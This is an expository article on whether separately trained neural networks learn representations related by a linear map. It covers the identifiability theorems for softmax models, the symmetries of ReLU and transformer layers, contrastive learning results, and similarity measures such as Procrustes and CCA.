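# Do independently trained neural networks learn the same representation up to a linear transformation?

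## What does it mean for two latent spaces to agree up to a linear transformation?

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the previous layer's numbers. A layer with p units therefore turns each input into a list of p numbers, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a p-dimensional space, called the layer's latent space.

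Two networks trained separately on the same task often perform about equally well but represent the same input with quite different lists of numbers. The difference may be superficial, in that a single matrix might turn the first network's list into the second's for every input. If such a matrix exists and is invertible, the two latent spaces agree up to a linear transformation. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces related questions through cognitive science and neuroscience, back to Locke's puzzle about whether two people see the same colours.

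### From activations to probabilities

To compare two networks, researchers feed both the same n inputs and record the activations of one layer in each. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the result for each network as an n by p matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. For example, ten thousand images and a layer of 512 units give a matrix with 10,000 rows and 512 columns. The rows of the two matrices correspond because the inputs are the same, but the columns do not. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in random order, both fixed by a number called the seed. With a different seed, unit 7 may come to respond to something else entirely. The second network may also have a different number of units.

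At the output end many classifiers and language models share a simple form, which Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, wrote down for all of them at once. The network computes a vector f(x), the embedding, for the input x. For every possible answer y it holds another vector of the same length, g(y), the unembedding. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products gives their inner product, a raw score called the logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each by the total, so that they become probabilities:

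p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)), where the sum runs over all candidate answers y′.

In an image classifier, f is the whole network up to the last layer before the logits, and g(y) is the column of the final weight matrix for label y. In a GPT-type language model, x is the text so far, y is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and g is a lookup table with one vector per token.

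### Why the coordinates are arbitrary

The formula depends on f and g only through their inner product, and many different pairs of vectors have the same inner product. Take a toy model with two dimensions and two labels, where g(cat) = (1, 0) and g(dog) = (0, 1). An image with f(x) = (2, 1) gets logits 2 and 1, so the predicted probability of "cat" is 73%. Now let the matrix A send every embedding (a, b) to (a + b, b), so that f(x) becomes (3, 1), and change g(cat) to (1, −1) to compensate. The logits are still 2 and 1. A second image, with embedding (−1, 2), moves to (1, 2) and keeps its logits of −1 and 2. The two models can't be told apart from their outputs, but the angle between the two images' embeddings has changed from 90 degrees to 45.

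The same change works with any invertible matrix A and at any linear step. If a layer multiplies the vector h by a weight matrix W, we can replace h by Ah and W by WA⁻¹, and the output stays the same because WA⁻¹Ah = Wh. In the softmax model, f becomes Af and g becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀg. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives the argument in matrix form. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) and *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) use a term from physics, gauge freedom, for this freedom to choose A. The outputs are the same for every choice, so more training data for the task can't determine A.

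### What a nonlinearity rules out

Most layers inside a network are not purely linear. A common design follows each matrix with the ReLU function, which keeps each unit's value if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The argument then fails for most matrices. For example, ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, −3) into (1, 0). Rotating them by a quarter turn first gives (1, 1) and (3, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. No later matrix can turn the unrotated outputs into the rotated ones, because it would have to send (1, 0) to both (1, 1) and (3, 1).

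Some matrices do pass through ReLU. Reordering the units before ReLU has the same effect as reordering them afterwards, and multiplying a unit by a positive number before ReLU multiplies its output by that number. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, proved that permutations, positive rescalings and their combinations are the only matrices that pass through ReLU. Only permutations pass through the sigmoid function, and with no nonlinearity every invertible matrix does. They also tested this on a small image network. They transformed one layer just before its ReLU, froze everything up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. The network lost far less accuracy after a random permutation with rescaling than after a random rotation.

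A whole ReLU network can still have further symmetries that can't be found by examining any single layer. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every architecture with at least two units in its input and hidden layers has a region of weight settings where the only symmetries are permutation and positive rescaling. It also constructs a region where other symmetries exist even though no unit is superfluous.

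Hidden representations can differ much more when networks have more units than they need. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, showed that in such a network with one hidden layer, one can add features that the output ignores, duplicate features and rescale them without changing the function the network computes. In small ReLU networks for the XOR task (answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on), these changes made the pairwise similarities between inputs almost uncorrelated across two networks that compute exactly the same function. An added feature need not be a linear combination of the old ones, so computing the same function does not guarantee that two networks' hidden layers are linearly related.

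In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the allowed transformations differ by component. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025), feed-forward layers allow only permutations when they use the smooth nonlinearity GELU. The residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to, allows any rotation or reflection if the model normalises it with RMSNorm, which rescales a vector by its overall size. Attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, allow any invertible matrix.

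An exact symmetry is a change that can be made to a single network without affecting its output. Two separately trained networks may differ by more than the symmetries of a layer, so how they differ has to be measured. Godfrey and colleagues did this by stitching 32 pairs of image networks trained from different seeds, feeding the activations of one network through a small trained map into the later layers of the other. When the map could only permute and positively rescale units, the stitched network came within 10% of the originals' accuracy at all but one layer. With an arbitrary linear map plus a shift, it nearly matched them. Reordering and rescaling units therefore accounts for much of the difference between these networks, and a general linear map can absorb most of the rest.

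### A ladder of maps

So "the same representation" can mean several things, depending on which maps we ignore. The table lists them from strictest to loosest. The last column uses an example in which the inputs are dots that form a capital F on graph paper.

| Map from h to h′ | What it preserves | What happens to the F |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: h | Everything | It stays put |
| Permutation: Ph | Each unit's activations, under a new index; all distances and angles | The axes trade places, so the F flips across the diagonal |
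| Orthogonal: Qh | Distances and angles, though no longer the individual units | It turns about the origin, perhaps mirrored |
| Rigid: Qh + b | Distances between points, though not their distance from the origin | It turns and slides |
| Invertible linear: Ah | The origin, straight lines, parallels, proportions along a line | It slants and stretches, like bad italics |
| Affine: Ah + b | Straight lines, parallels, proportions along a line | It slants, stretches and slides |
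| Arbitrary one-to-one: φ(h) | Only that distinct points stay distinct | Its dots may land anywhere |

Affine maps include all rigid maps and all linear maps. Neither of these two classes contains the other, because rigid maps can move the origin and linear maps can change distances. Rescaling the units of a ReLU layer by positive factors is an invertible linear map, but generally not an orthogonal one.

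Agreement up to an invertible linear map A is appealing because any linear classifier on one space has a counterpart on the other that gives every input the same score. Klabunde and colleagues report that researchers disagree over whether a similarity measure should ignore such maps. One camp argues that it should, as canonical correlation analysis (CCA) does, because a following linear layer could reverse any of them. Kornblith and colleagues object that A affects training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, and stretching the space changes those directions. They also found that networks with different initialisations, trained on the same small images, had similar leading directions of variation, which a measure that ignores stretching would discard. Their own score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), ignores only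 rotations, reflections and overall scale. The disagreement is partly about what the measure is for. The outputs alone don't determine A, but the training procedure may well narrow the possibilities.

If any map between two latent spaces is allowed, the claim that they agree has almost no content. Suppose two networks each give distinct vectors to a million distinct images. Pairing each image's vector in the first space with its vector in the second gives a perfect one-to-one map, whatever the networks have learned. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* for the related problem of matching a network's internal states to the steps of a hypothesised algorithm. If the map is unrestricted, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions, chiefly that no layer gives two different inputs the same internal state.

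The proof shows only that a map exists, and such a map might badly overfit. Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible nonlinear maps and tested them on held-out data. The language models had to complete a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and the test was whether swapping internal states changed the answer as the algorithm predicted. The nonlinear maps reached 100% on this test even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained model. A linear map's success is informative because linear maps can fail the test.

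### From word vectors to repeated training runs

Linear maps between separately learned spaces had an early success in translation. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) trained simple networks, separately for each language, to give each word a vector based on the words around it. They then took the 5,000 most frequent English words and used least squares to fit a matrix W that mapped each word's vector to the vector of its Spanish translation. They multiplied the vectors of the next 1,000 English words by W and looked up the nearest Spanish vectors. The exact dictionary translation came first 33% of the time and was among the top five 51% of the time, compared with 13% and 24% for a method based on similar spelling. For English to Czech, where spelling helps less, the linear map scored 27% and 47%. Training on several billion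 words of news text raised the English–Spanish figures to 53% and 75%.

Mikolov and colleagues got their best English-to-Spanish result on the smaller corpus by mapping 800 dimensions to 200, so W discarded information and had no inverse, although they described the map as a rotation and scaling. A single linear map was also only a useful approximation across the whole vocabulary. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) reports fitting separate matrices in different neighbourhoods of the space and finding that they differed more the further apart the neighbourhoods were.

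Two languages differ in their data as well as in their training runs. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) kept the data the same. They trained four copies of a network close to AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, on the same images from four random initialisations. All four reached an accuracy between 58.6% and 58.9%. They then paired each unit of one network with the unit of another whose activations correlated with it most. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features appeared in both networks and others had no single counterpart. Matches were closest in the first layer and poorest in the fourth.

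They explained the failures of one-to-one matching by suggesting that two networks can span the same subspace with different axes. For example, one network might use six units to cover the variation among faces and the other five, which would leave the sixth unit without a match. They also asked whether one space was a rotated, or more generally an affine, version of the other. When they predicted each unit from a few units of the other network, the results suggested that the map might break up into smaller maps between such subspaces. Five years later, Roeder and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect linear agreement at the last layer. They proved that, under certain conditions, two softmax models with identical probabilities must have linearly related embeddings.

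### What is at stake in practice

Much of what researchers learn about a network is expressed as a vector in one of its latent spaces. A linear probe is a vector whose inner product with the activations predicts some property of the input. A steering direction is a vector added to the activations to change the model's behaviour. To use either vector in another network, researchers need to know how the two networks' latent spaces relate.

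In the first version of the toy model, the probe (1, 0) reads out the cat score. If we copy it unchanged into the second version, it gives the second image a score of 1 instead of −1, which wrongly counts as evidence for a cat. The correct probe for the second version is (1, −1).

Even when the matrix relating two spaces is known, a probe and a steering direction transfer by different rules. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes the procedure for two language models whose spaces differ in dimension. It fits one affine map from model A to model B on neutral text, and another from B back to A. A steering direction is a displacement, so it is multiplied by the first map's matrix, and the map's constant shift does not affect it. A probe has to give B's activations the score that A's would have received, so it is multiplied by the transpose of the second map's matrix.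 In the toy model, the vector (0, 1) stays the same if it is a probe and becomes (1, 1) if it is a direction. The two rules give the same vector only when the map is orthogonal.

Comparisons within a space are even more fragile. A researcher who found the representations of the two toy images at a right angle might conclude that the model treats the images as unrelated, but in the equivalent model, which gives the same probabilities for every input, the angle is 45 degrees. A rotation from one network's space to another's preserves angles, but a linear transformation in general does not.

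## When must two models with the same predictions have linearly related representations?

As the cat-and-dog model above showed, multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix and adjusting the unembeddings to match leaves the predictions unchanged. Roeder and colleagues proved a converse. Let f∗ and f′ be the embedding functions of two softmax models. Suppose that their embeddings have the same dimension M and that both models give every label the same probability on every input. If the labels are varied enough, there is an invertible M by M matrix A such that f′(x) = A f∗(x) for all inputs x.

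### The proof

Pick an input x and two labels, y₁ and y₂. Both models assign the same probabilities, so they also agree on the ratio between the probabilities of these two labels:

p′(y₁ | x) / p′(y₂ | x) = p∗(y₁ | x) / p∗(y₂ | x)

Within one model the normaliser, the sum in the softmax's denominator, is the same for y₁ and y₂, so it cancels:

exp(f′(x) · g′(y₁)) / exp(f′(x) · g′(y₂)) = exp(f∗(x) · g∗(y₁)) / exp(f∗(x) · g∗(y₂))

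This step removes the only part of the softmax that would cause trouble, since the normaliser depends on the embedding in a complicated nonlinear way. Only exponentials remain, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

(g′(y₁) − g′(y₂)) · f′(x) = (g∗(y₁) − g∗(y₂)) · f∗(x)

This is a single linear equation connecting the two embeddings of x. It fixes f′(x) along one direction only, so determining all M coordinates takes M equations, and hence M pairs of labels. Write the M differences between g′ vectors as the columns of a matrix L′, and the differences for the same pairs under g∗ as the columns of a matrix L∗. The M equations then become

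L′ᵀ f′(x) = L∗ᵀ f∗(x)

If L′ has an inverse, we can solve for f′(x):

f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ L∗ᵀ f∗(x)

The matrix A is therefore (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ L∗ᵀ, and it is invertible if L∗ is. A does not depend on x, so one matrix works for every input. One can compute A from the two lists of label vectors without running either network. A different choice of label pairs gives the same A, provided the embeddings span the whole space.

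If f′ = A f∗, the last equation before the stacking can hold for all inputs only if differences between label vectors are multiplied by (A⁻¹)ᵀ. The predictions fix the label vectors themselves only up to a common shift, because adding the same vector to every g′(y) changes all the logits for an input by the same amount, which the softmax ignores. Roeder and colleagues' statement that an invertible matrix also relates the label vectors themselves is therefore slightly too strong. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, avoid the problem by stating the rule for each label's difference from a reference label.

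### An example with three labels

Take M = 2 and three labels. The starred model gives them the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the primed model gives them (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). An input with f∗ = (a, b) has logits 0, a and b in the starred model. If its embedding in the primed model is (u, v), its logits there are 0, 2u and u + v. Both models give the first label a logit of 0, so equal probabilities require the other logits to match as well. Hence 2u = a and u + v = b, which gives

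f′ = (a/2, b − a/2)

Here is what happens to two inputs:

| | f∗ | f′ | Logits in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | 0, 2, 0 |
| Second input | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0, 0, 2 |

Both models give the first input a probability of 79% for the second label and 11% for each of the others. But the angle between the two inputs' embeddings is 90 degrees in the starred model (cosine 0) and 135 degrees in the primed model (cosine −0.71).

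Without the third label, only the equation 2u = a is left, and v can be anything. It could equal a² or the brightness of the image, and the predictions would be the same.

### The diversity condition

To rule this out, Roeder and colleagues assume that there are M pairs of labels for which both L′ and L∗ are invertible. This assumption, which they call the diversity condition, means that the M difference vectors in each matrix span the whole space.

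With K labels, every difference between two label vectors can be written in terms of the K − 1 differences from one reference label, so at most K − 1 differences are independent. Having M independent differences therefore requires at least M + 1 labels. Language models usually have far more labels than this. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, as Nielsen and colleagues note, while its embeddings have around a thousand dimensions. Image classifiers often have too few. ResNet-50 has 2,048-dimensional embeddings but is usually trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so its predictions can constrain at most 999 of those dimensions, or nine if it is trained on a ten-class dataset.

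Having enough labels doesn't guarantee diversity, because all the label vectors could lie in one plane. Roeder and colleagues consider this unlikely, since training starts from random weights and such an exact coincidence has probability zero. This argument rules out only exact dependence. If the label vectors vary very little in some directions after training, L′ still has an inverse, but its entries are large and magnify any small disagreement between the two models' predictions.

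If two models make the same predictions, only one of them needs to be checked for diversity. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as diverse if its embeddings span the space and its label differences do too. Suppose the starred model is diverse. Choose M inputs whose embeddings in that model are linearly independent, and let the columns of F∗ and F′ be the two models' embeddings of those inputs. The proof's equation becomes L′ᵀF′ = L∗ᵀF∗. The right-hand side is invertible, so the M by M matrices L′ and F′ are invertible too, and the primed model is also diverse.

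### Which models and which layer

Roeder and colleagues show that BERT and many contrastive models have the required form, as do the classifiers and GPT-type models described earlier. BERT is a language model trained to fill in hidden words, and its labels are the candidates for each hidden word.

Contrastive models learn without human labels by telling matching items from non-matching ones. In contrastive predictive coding, the network sees one patch of an image and must pick out another patch of the same image from among distractors. A patch serves as the label y, and the network g turns patches into vectors. The diversity condition is easier to satisfy here because the supply of patches is practically unlimited.

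The theorem doesn't cover word2vec, the family of methods Mikolov and colleagues used in their translation experiments, because word2vec applies an additional nonlinearity to the score.

In all these models, the result applies only to f(x), the vector that enters the final inner product. Taking logarithms produced linear equations because the logits are linear in f(x). The logits are a nonlinear function of earlier layers, so the same calculation for those layers would give nonlinear equations. The small XOR networks described above show that hidden layers can differ by more than a linear transformation even when the networks compute the same function.

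Many classifiers also add a constant, called a bias, to each logit. Roeder and colleagues handle this by appending a 1 to every embedding and each label's bias to its vector. The resulting map between the original embeddings can include a shift, so f′ is an affine function of f∗.

### Do trained models meet the premises?

The theorem assumes that the two models' predictions are exactly equal, but real training runs give slightly different predictions. The usual argument for applying it anyway considers an ideal limit in which both models can represent the true data distribution and training on unlimited data brings both to the lowest possible loss. Both models then reproduce the true distribution, so their predictions are equal and the theorem applies.

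Marconato and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that language models can reach this limit. First, a fixed embedding dimension restricts which distributions a model can express, and possibly no finite dimension is enough. Second, the softmax gives every token a positive probability, while some sequences of tokens never occur in real text. If a token never follows a given text, the loss keeps falling as the token's logit goes to minus infinity, so the loss has no minimum that two runs could both reach. Classifiers have the same problem when each training image has only one correct label, because the loss can approach zero but never reach it.

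Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* that the models don't have to match the true distribution, as long as there is a single best approximation to it and training finds it. They show that, for given label vectors, each input has one best embedding if every label has a positive probability for that input and the label vectors are diverse. They regard the positive-probability condition as trivially satisfied in GPT-type models because they assume that any token might come next. That assumption conflicts with Marconato and colleagues' point about impossible text.

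Training chooses the label vectors as well as the embeddings, and when the embedding has too few dimensions for the data, several choices of label vectors can tie for the best fit. Suppose there are three kinds of input and three labels, and inputs of each kind have their own label 80% of the time and each of the other two labels 10% of the time. A model with a one-dimensional embedding has to place the labels on a line, and the best fit puts one of them in the middle. Because the data are symmetric in the labels, any of the three can be in the middle at the same loss.

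If a run puts label 2 in the middle, the embeddings of the three kinds of input are proportional to −1, 0 and 1. If it puts label 1 in the middle, they are proportional to 0, −1 and 1. No multiplier turns one list into the other. Both runs have reached the global minimum, and both satisfy diversity because there are three labels and M = 1 requires only two. The theorem doesn't apply because the runs make different predictions. Two models can therefore reach the lowest possible loss without having linearly related representations.

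The theorem's conclusion can fail when the two models' predictions are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models' predictions, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, can be arbitrarily small while their embeddings are far from linearly related.

### Models with different dimensions or unused directions

Two models of different sizes usually have embeddings of different dimensions, which no invertible matrix can relate. Marconato and colleagues extended the theorem to such pairs, and to models that don't satisfy the diversity condition.

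Part of an embedding may never affect the logits. Suppose a model has embeddings (a, b, c) and label vectors (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The logits are 0, a and b, so c has no effect on them. In one such model, c could be a². In another, c could be the brightness of the image, and a third model could have only the coordinates a and b. All three make the same predictions. Their embeddings share a and b, but the full embeddings of the first two models need not be linearly related.

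Marconato and colleagues call the number of dimensions that affect the logits the model's effective complexity. It is 2 in this example. In general, it depends on how the space spanned by the embeddings overlaps with the space spanned by the label differences. If the embeddings span the first and second axes of a three-dimensional space and the label differences span the first and third, only the first axis affects the logits, so the effective complexity is 1.

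They proved that two models make the same predictions exactly when they have the same effective complexity and invertible linear maps relate their effective parts. One map relates the projected embeddings, another relates the projected label differences, and together they must leave the logits unchanged. If both models are diverse and have the same dimension, the projections change nothing and the result reduces to Roeder and colleagues' theorem.

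Since this holds in both directions, two models that make the same predictions have the same effective complexity. Suppose a model with 768-dimensional embeddings and one with 1,600-dimensional embeddings make identical predictions. Both have an effective complexity of at most 768, so at least 832 embedding dimensions of the larger model have no effect on its output. Identical predictions are therefore a demanding assumption for models of different sizes. If the larger model satisfies diversity, no model with a smaller embedding can match its predictions exactly.

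The two models also need the same set of labels, so the result doesn't apply to two language models that split text into different tokens. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for the tokens that two vocabularies share.

The theorem puts no limit on how large or distorted the unused part of an embedding may be, but some indirect evidence suggests that it is small in practice. Researchers often plot embeddings and label vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which shows the directions in which the vectors vary most. These plots have repeatedly shown parallel differences between related items. For example, the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest". Large distortions in the unused part would dominate the plots and hide these parallels. Marconato and colleagues conclude that something other than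 the predictions narrows down which models people find. Perhaps the chosen dimension satisfies diversity, or perhaps the architecture or the training algorithm tends to produce embeddings with little unused content.

### Origins in nonlinear independent component analysis

The proof technique comes from independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering hidden signals from mixtures of them, such as individual speakers' voices from recordings made by several microphones. Comon proved in 1994 that ICA can recover the signals up to their order and scale if the mixing is linear, the signals are statistically independent, and at most one of them has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. If the mixing can be any nonlinear function, recovery is impossible without further assumptions, because many different sets of independent signals could have produced the same data.

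Hyvärinen and Morioka got around this in 2016 for signals whose statistics change over time. They cut a recording into segments and trained a network to classify which segment each data point came from. Under their assumptions, the last hidden layer recovers a fixed function of each signal, up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner generalised the approach to other kinds of side information in 2018, and Khemakhem and colleagues extended it in 2020 to energy-based models, a broad class that describes probabilities through an unnormalised score.

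Roeder and colleagues describe their proof as similar to these earlier ones but simpler, because it involves no hidden signals. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner had to assume that an invertible function turns the hidden signals into the observed data. Without this assumption, Roeder and colleagues can apply their result to text and photographs, where nobody knows what the true signals would be. Their conclusion is weaker, because it shows only that the two models' embeddings are linearly related to each other, not that they match anything in the world.

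Nelson and colleagues give these two kinds of result separate names. A representation is statistically identifiable if every training run that reaches the minimum gives the same representation, and structurally identifiable if every such run recovers the true factors behind the data. Statistical identifiability comes from mathematical statistics, while structural identifiability comes from econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl discussed it in 1950. Both definitions require a match only up to a stated class of maps, and both allow an error ε. After applying the best map in the class, the remaining distance must be at most ε for essentially every input.

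Everyone who fits a straight line to enough data from a curve gets the same slope. The slope is therefore statistically identifiable, even though the line is not the curve that generated the data. Similarly, the representations of two language models could match perfectly up to a linear map and still be inaccurate in the same way. Agreement between training runs is evidence about the data and the training objective, but treating it as evidence about the truth requires further assumptions.

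### Contrastive settings that leave only a rotation

Some training objectives allow only certain invertible matrices A. In the simplest case, the same network computes both f and g, as in some forms of deep metric learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together. By the rules above, differences between the network's vectors must then be transformed by A, because the vectors are embeddings, and by (A⁻¹)ᵀ, because they are also label vectors. If the differences span the space, then A = (A⁻¹)ᵀ, or AᵀA = I. A is therefore orthogonal, so lengths and angles are the same in both models.

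Contrastive learning can also recover the true factors behind the data, given assumptions about how the data arise. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves this for InfoNCE, a common contrastive loss that rewards a network for picking an input's true partner from a set of random alternatives. The proof assumes that each input's true factors are a point drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional sphere, and that its partner's factors are close to its own, with deviations equally likely in every direction. A network that minimises the loss then recovers the factors up to an orthogonal map. This is because the network must preserve distances between the factors, and the only maps that do so on a sphere are rotations and reflections.

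The two members of a real training pair are unlikely to differ equally in every direction. In image training, a pair is often two altered copies of one picture, and the alterations may change the colours a lot but the object's shape hardly at all. *InfoNCE* (2024) modifies the loss to learn how much each factor varies between partners. Unequal variation then reduces the ambiguity, because the unknown rotation can mix only factors that vary by the same amount.

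In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved a similar result for LeJEPA, a method that trains without labels or negative examples. Its training loss has two parts. An alignment term pulls together the embeddings of related views, such as neighbouring frames of a video, and a regulariser pushes the distribution of embeddings towards a Gaussian with the same spread in all directions. Without the regulariser, the network could satisfy the alignment term by giving every input the same embedding.

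Suppose that the true factors z are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and that the next view has factors z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η, where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Klindt and colleagues split each coordinate of the embedding, as a function of z, into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between the two views, the linear part has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. For ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinearity therefore lowers the correlation and raises the alignment loss. At the minimum, the embedding is linear in the true factors, and the linear map must be orthogonal because of the Gaussian constraint. Two runs that reach this minimum recover Qz and Q′z for some orthogonal Q and Q′, so their embeddings are also related by an orthogonal map.

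The result still holds approximately when training is imperfect. If the embeddings have exactly the required covariance and the alignment loss exceeds its minimum by δ, their mean squared distance from a rotation of the true factors is at most D + D², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.018, D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.11, which is small when each factor has a variance of 1.

The assumption about the world matters much more. Klindt and colleagues also proved that when a world has independent factors, unchanging statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian factors guarantee a linear result. For other distributions, the most predictable feature of a factor still consistently rises or consistently falls as the factor increases, but along a curve. Even with Gaussian factors, a rotation can mix factors such as position and colour. *DSReg* (2026) therefore treats recovery up to a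 linear map as a weaker goal than recovering each factor separately, up to relabelling and sign.

### Earlier layers

In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues described identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem. Nelson and colleagues have since proved a theorem that covers these layers. They divide a network at the layer of interest into an encoder, which computes the representation, and a decoder, which turns it into the output. Their main example is the masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in the hidden parts of an image. It is trained to minimise squared error, and the only function that achieves the minimum is the average of all possible completions, weighted by their probabilities. Two runs that reach this minimum therefore produce the same output for every input.

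The theorem then needs a limit on how much the decoder distorts distances. A decoder d is locally bi-Lipschitz with constant 1 + L if, for points z and z′ that are close together,

‖z − z′‖ / (1 + L) ≤ ‖d(z) − d(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L) ‖z − z′‖

The plain L here is a number, unrelated to the matrices L′ and L∗. If L is 0, the decoder preserves all small distances exactly. If L is 0.1, two nearby points at distance 1 end up between 0.91 and 1.1 apart. Nelson and colleagues show that the two runs' representations then agree up to a rigid map with an error of at most

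ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ

where Δ is the diameter of the latent space and c_D depends only on its dimension D.

The proof connects the two latent spaces through their common output. One run's decoder maps an input's representation to the output, and the inverse of the other run's decoder maps that output to the other run's representation. Each step changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so together they change them by a factor of at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². Within a region of diameter Δ, no distance changes by more than (2L + L²)Δ. A 2001 theorem by Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä shows that a map that nearly preserves distances must be close to a rigid map, which preserves them exactly. The theorem also supplies the bound above.

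The theorem is consistent with the fact that we can multiply a hidden vector by any invertible matrix A and undo the change at the next linear step. If A stretches the space, the new decoder has to undo the stretching, which generally distorts distances more and so increases L. The theorem excludes such decoders, so it allows only nearly rigid maps instead of all invertible ones.

The result also requires the decoder to be smooth and to give different outputs for different representations, which fails if a ReLU in the decoder discards information. The representations must also fill a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Otherwise, the limit on local distortion would not carry over to points that are far apart.

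For language models, Nelson and colleagues take the last embedding f(x) as the decoder's output, but identical predictions fix f(x) only up to an invertible matrix. If both models in the three-label example had an extra layer just before the output layer that copied its input, this copying decoder would have L = 0. The two copied representations should then agree exactly up to a rigid map, but they differ by a map that changes angles. Getting a rigid map requires measuring the distortion all the way to something that the predictions fix completely, such as the differences between logits.

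The bound is also very loose. Nelson and colleagues compute c_D ≈ 18.8 for a three-dimensional latent space. If the decoder changes distances by at most 1%, so that L = 0.01, the bound is about 2.7 times the diameter of the whole space, which is no restriction. The bound falls below one diameter only when L is less than about 0.0014. Adding dimensions doesn't make c_D smaller. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that L is hard to measure in practice, but note that several common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances.

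The theorem gives a reason why intermediate layers might agree. If decoders preserve distances, the representations they decode can differ by little more than a rigid map. But the theorem can't explain how closely real networks agree. In the pairs of trained models that Nelson and colleagues tested, the best rigid map left an average error of only 10% to 21% of the latent space's diameter.

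## How is similarity measured when a linear map may separate two spaces?

Nelson and colleagues measured the error that remains after the best rigid map. If one space were a stretched copy of the other, a rigid map would leave a sizeable error, while a linear map would leave none. How different two networks appear therefore depends on which maps a measure allows, and the common measures allow different ones.

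Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two networks for the same n inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. Each column has its mean subtracted, which removes any shift of the origin. The two spaces agree up to a linear transformation if Y = XA for some invertible matrix A. For any matrix M, ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

### Measures that fit a map

The most direct test is to predict one space from the other. Linear regression finds the matrix B that brings XB closest to Y, and its score is the share of Y's variance that XB explains:

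R² = 1 − min ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖², where the minimum is over all matrices B.

An R² of 1 means that every unit of the second network is an exact linear combination of units of the first. The first network's units may not be linear combinations of the second's. For example, if Y contains only two of X's ten units, X predicts Y perfectly, but Y generally can't predict the other eight. Applying an invertible linear map to X leaves R² unchanged, because B can undo it. Stretching Y usually changes R², because errors along the stretched direction then have more weight in the score.

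The Procrustes distance allows only orthogonal maps:

d = min ‖XQ − Y‖, where the minimum is over all orthogonal matrices Q.

The best Q has an exact formula, and the resulting distance d satisfies d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2s. Here s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which are the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its main axes. Perfect agreement gives d = 0. Researchers often rescale both matrices beforehand to ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1 so that overall size doesn't matter. The distance then runs from 0 to √2, and s is a similarity score between 0 and 1. If one network has fewer units, researchers add columns of zeros to its matrix until the widths match.

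### Canonical correlation and its variants

Regression treats one network as the predictor and the other as the target, whereas canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats them alike. It looks for a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs, with correlation ρ₁. It then looks for another such pair, uncorrelated with the pair already found, and continues until the narrower space, with p dimensions, has no directions left. Two summaries are common:

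mean CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p

mean squared CCA = (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ²) / p

Either measure equals 1 exactly when the narrower space is a linear function of the wider one. That function is invertible if both spaces have p dimensions and the activations span them. Applying an invertible linear map to either space does not change either measure, because any weighted sum of the new units is also a weighted sum of the old ones.

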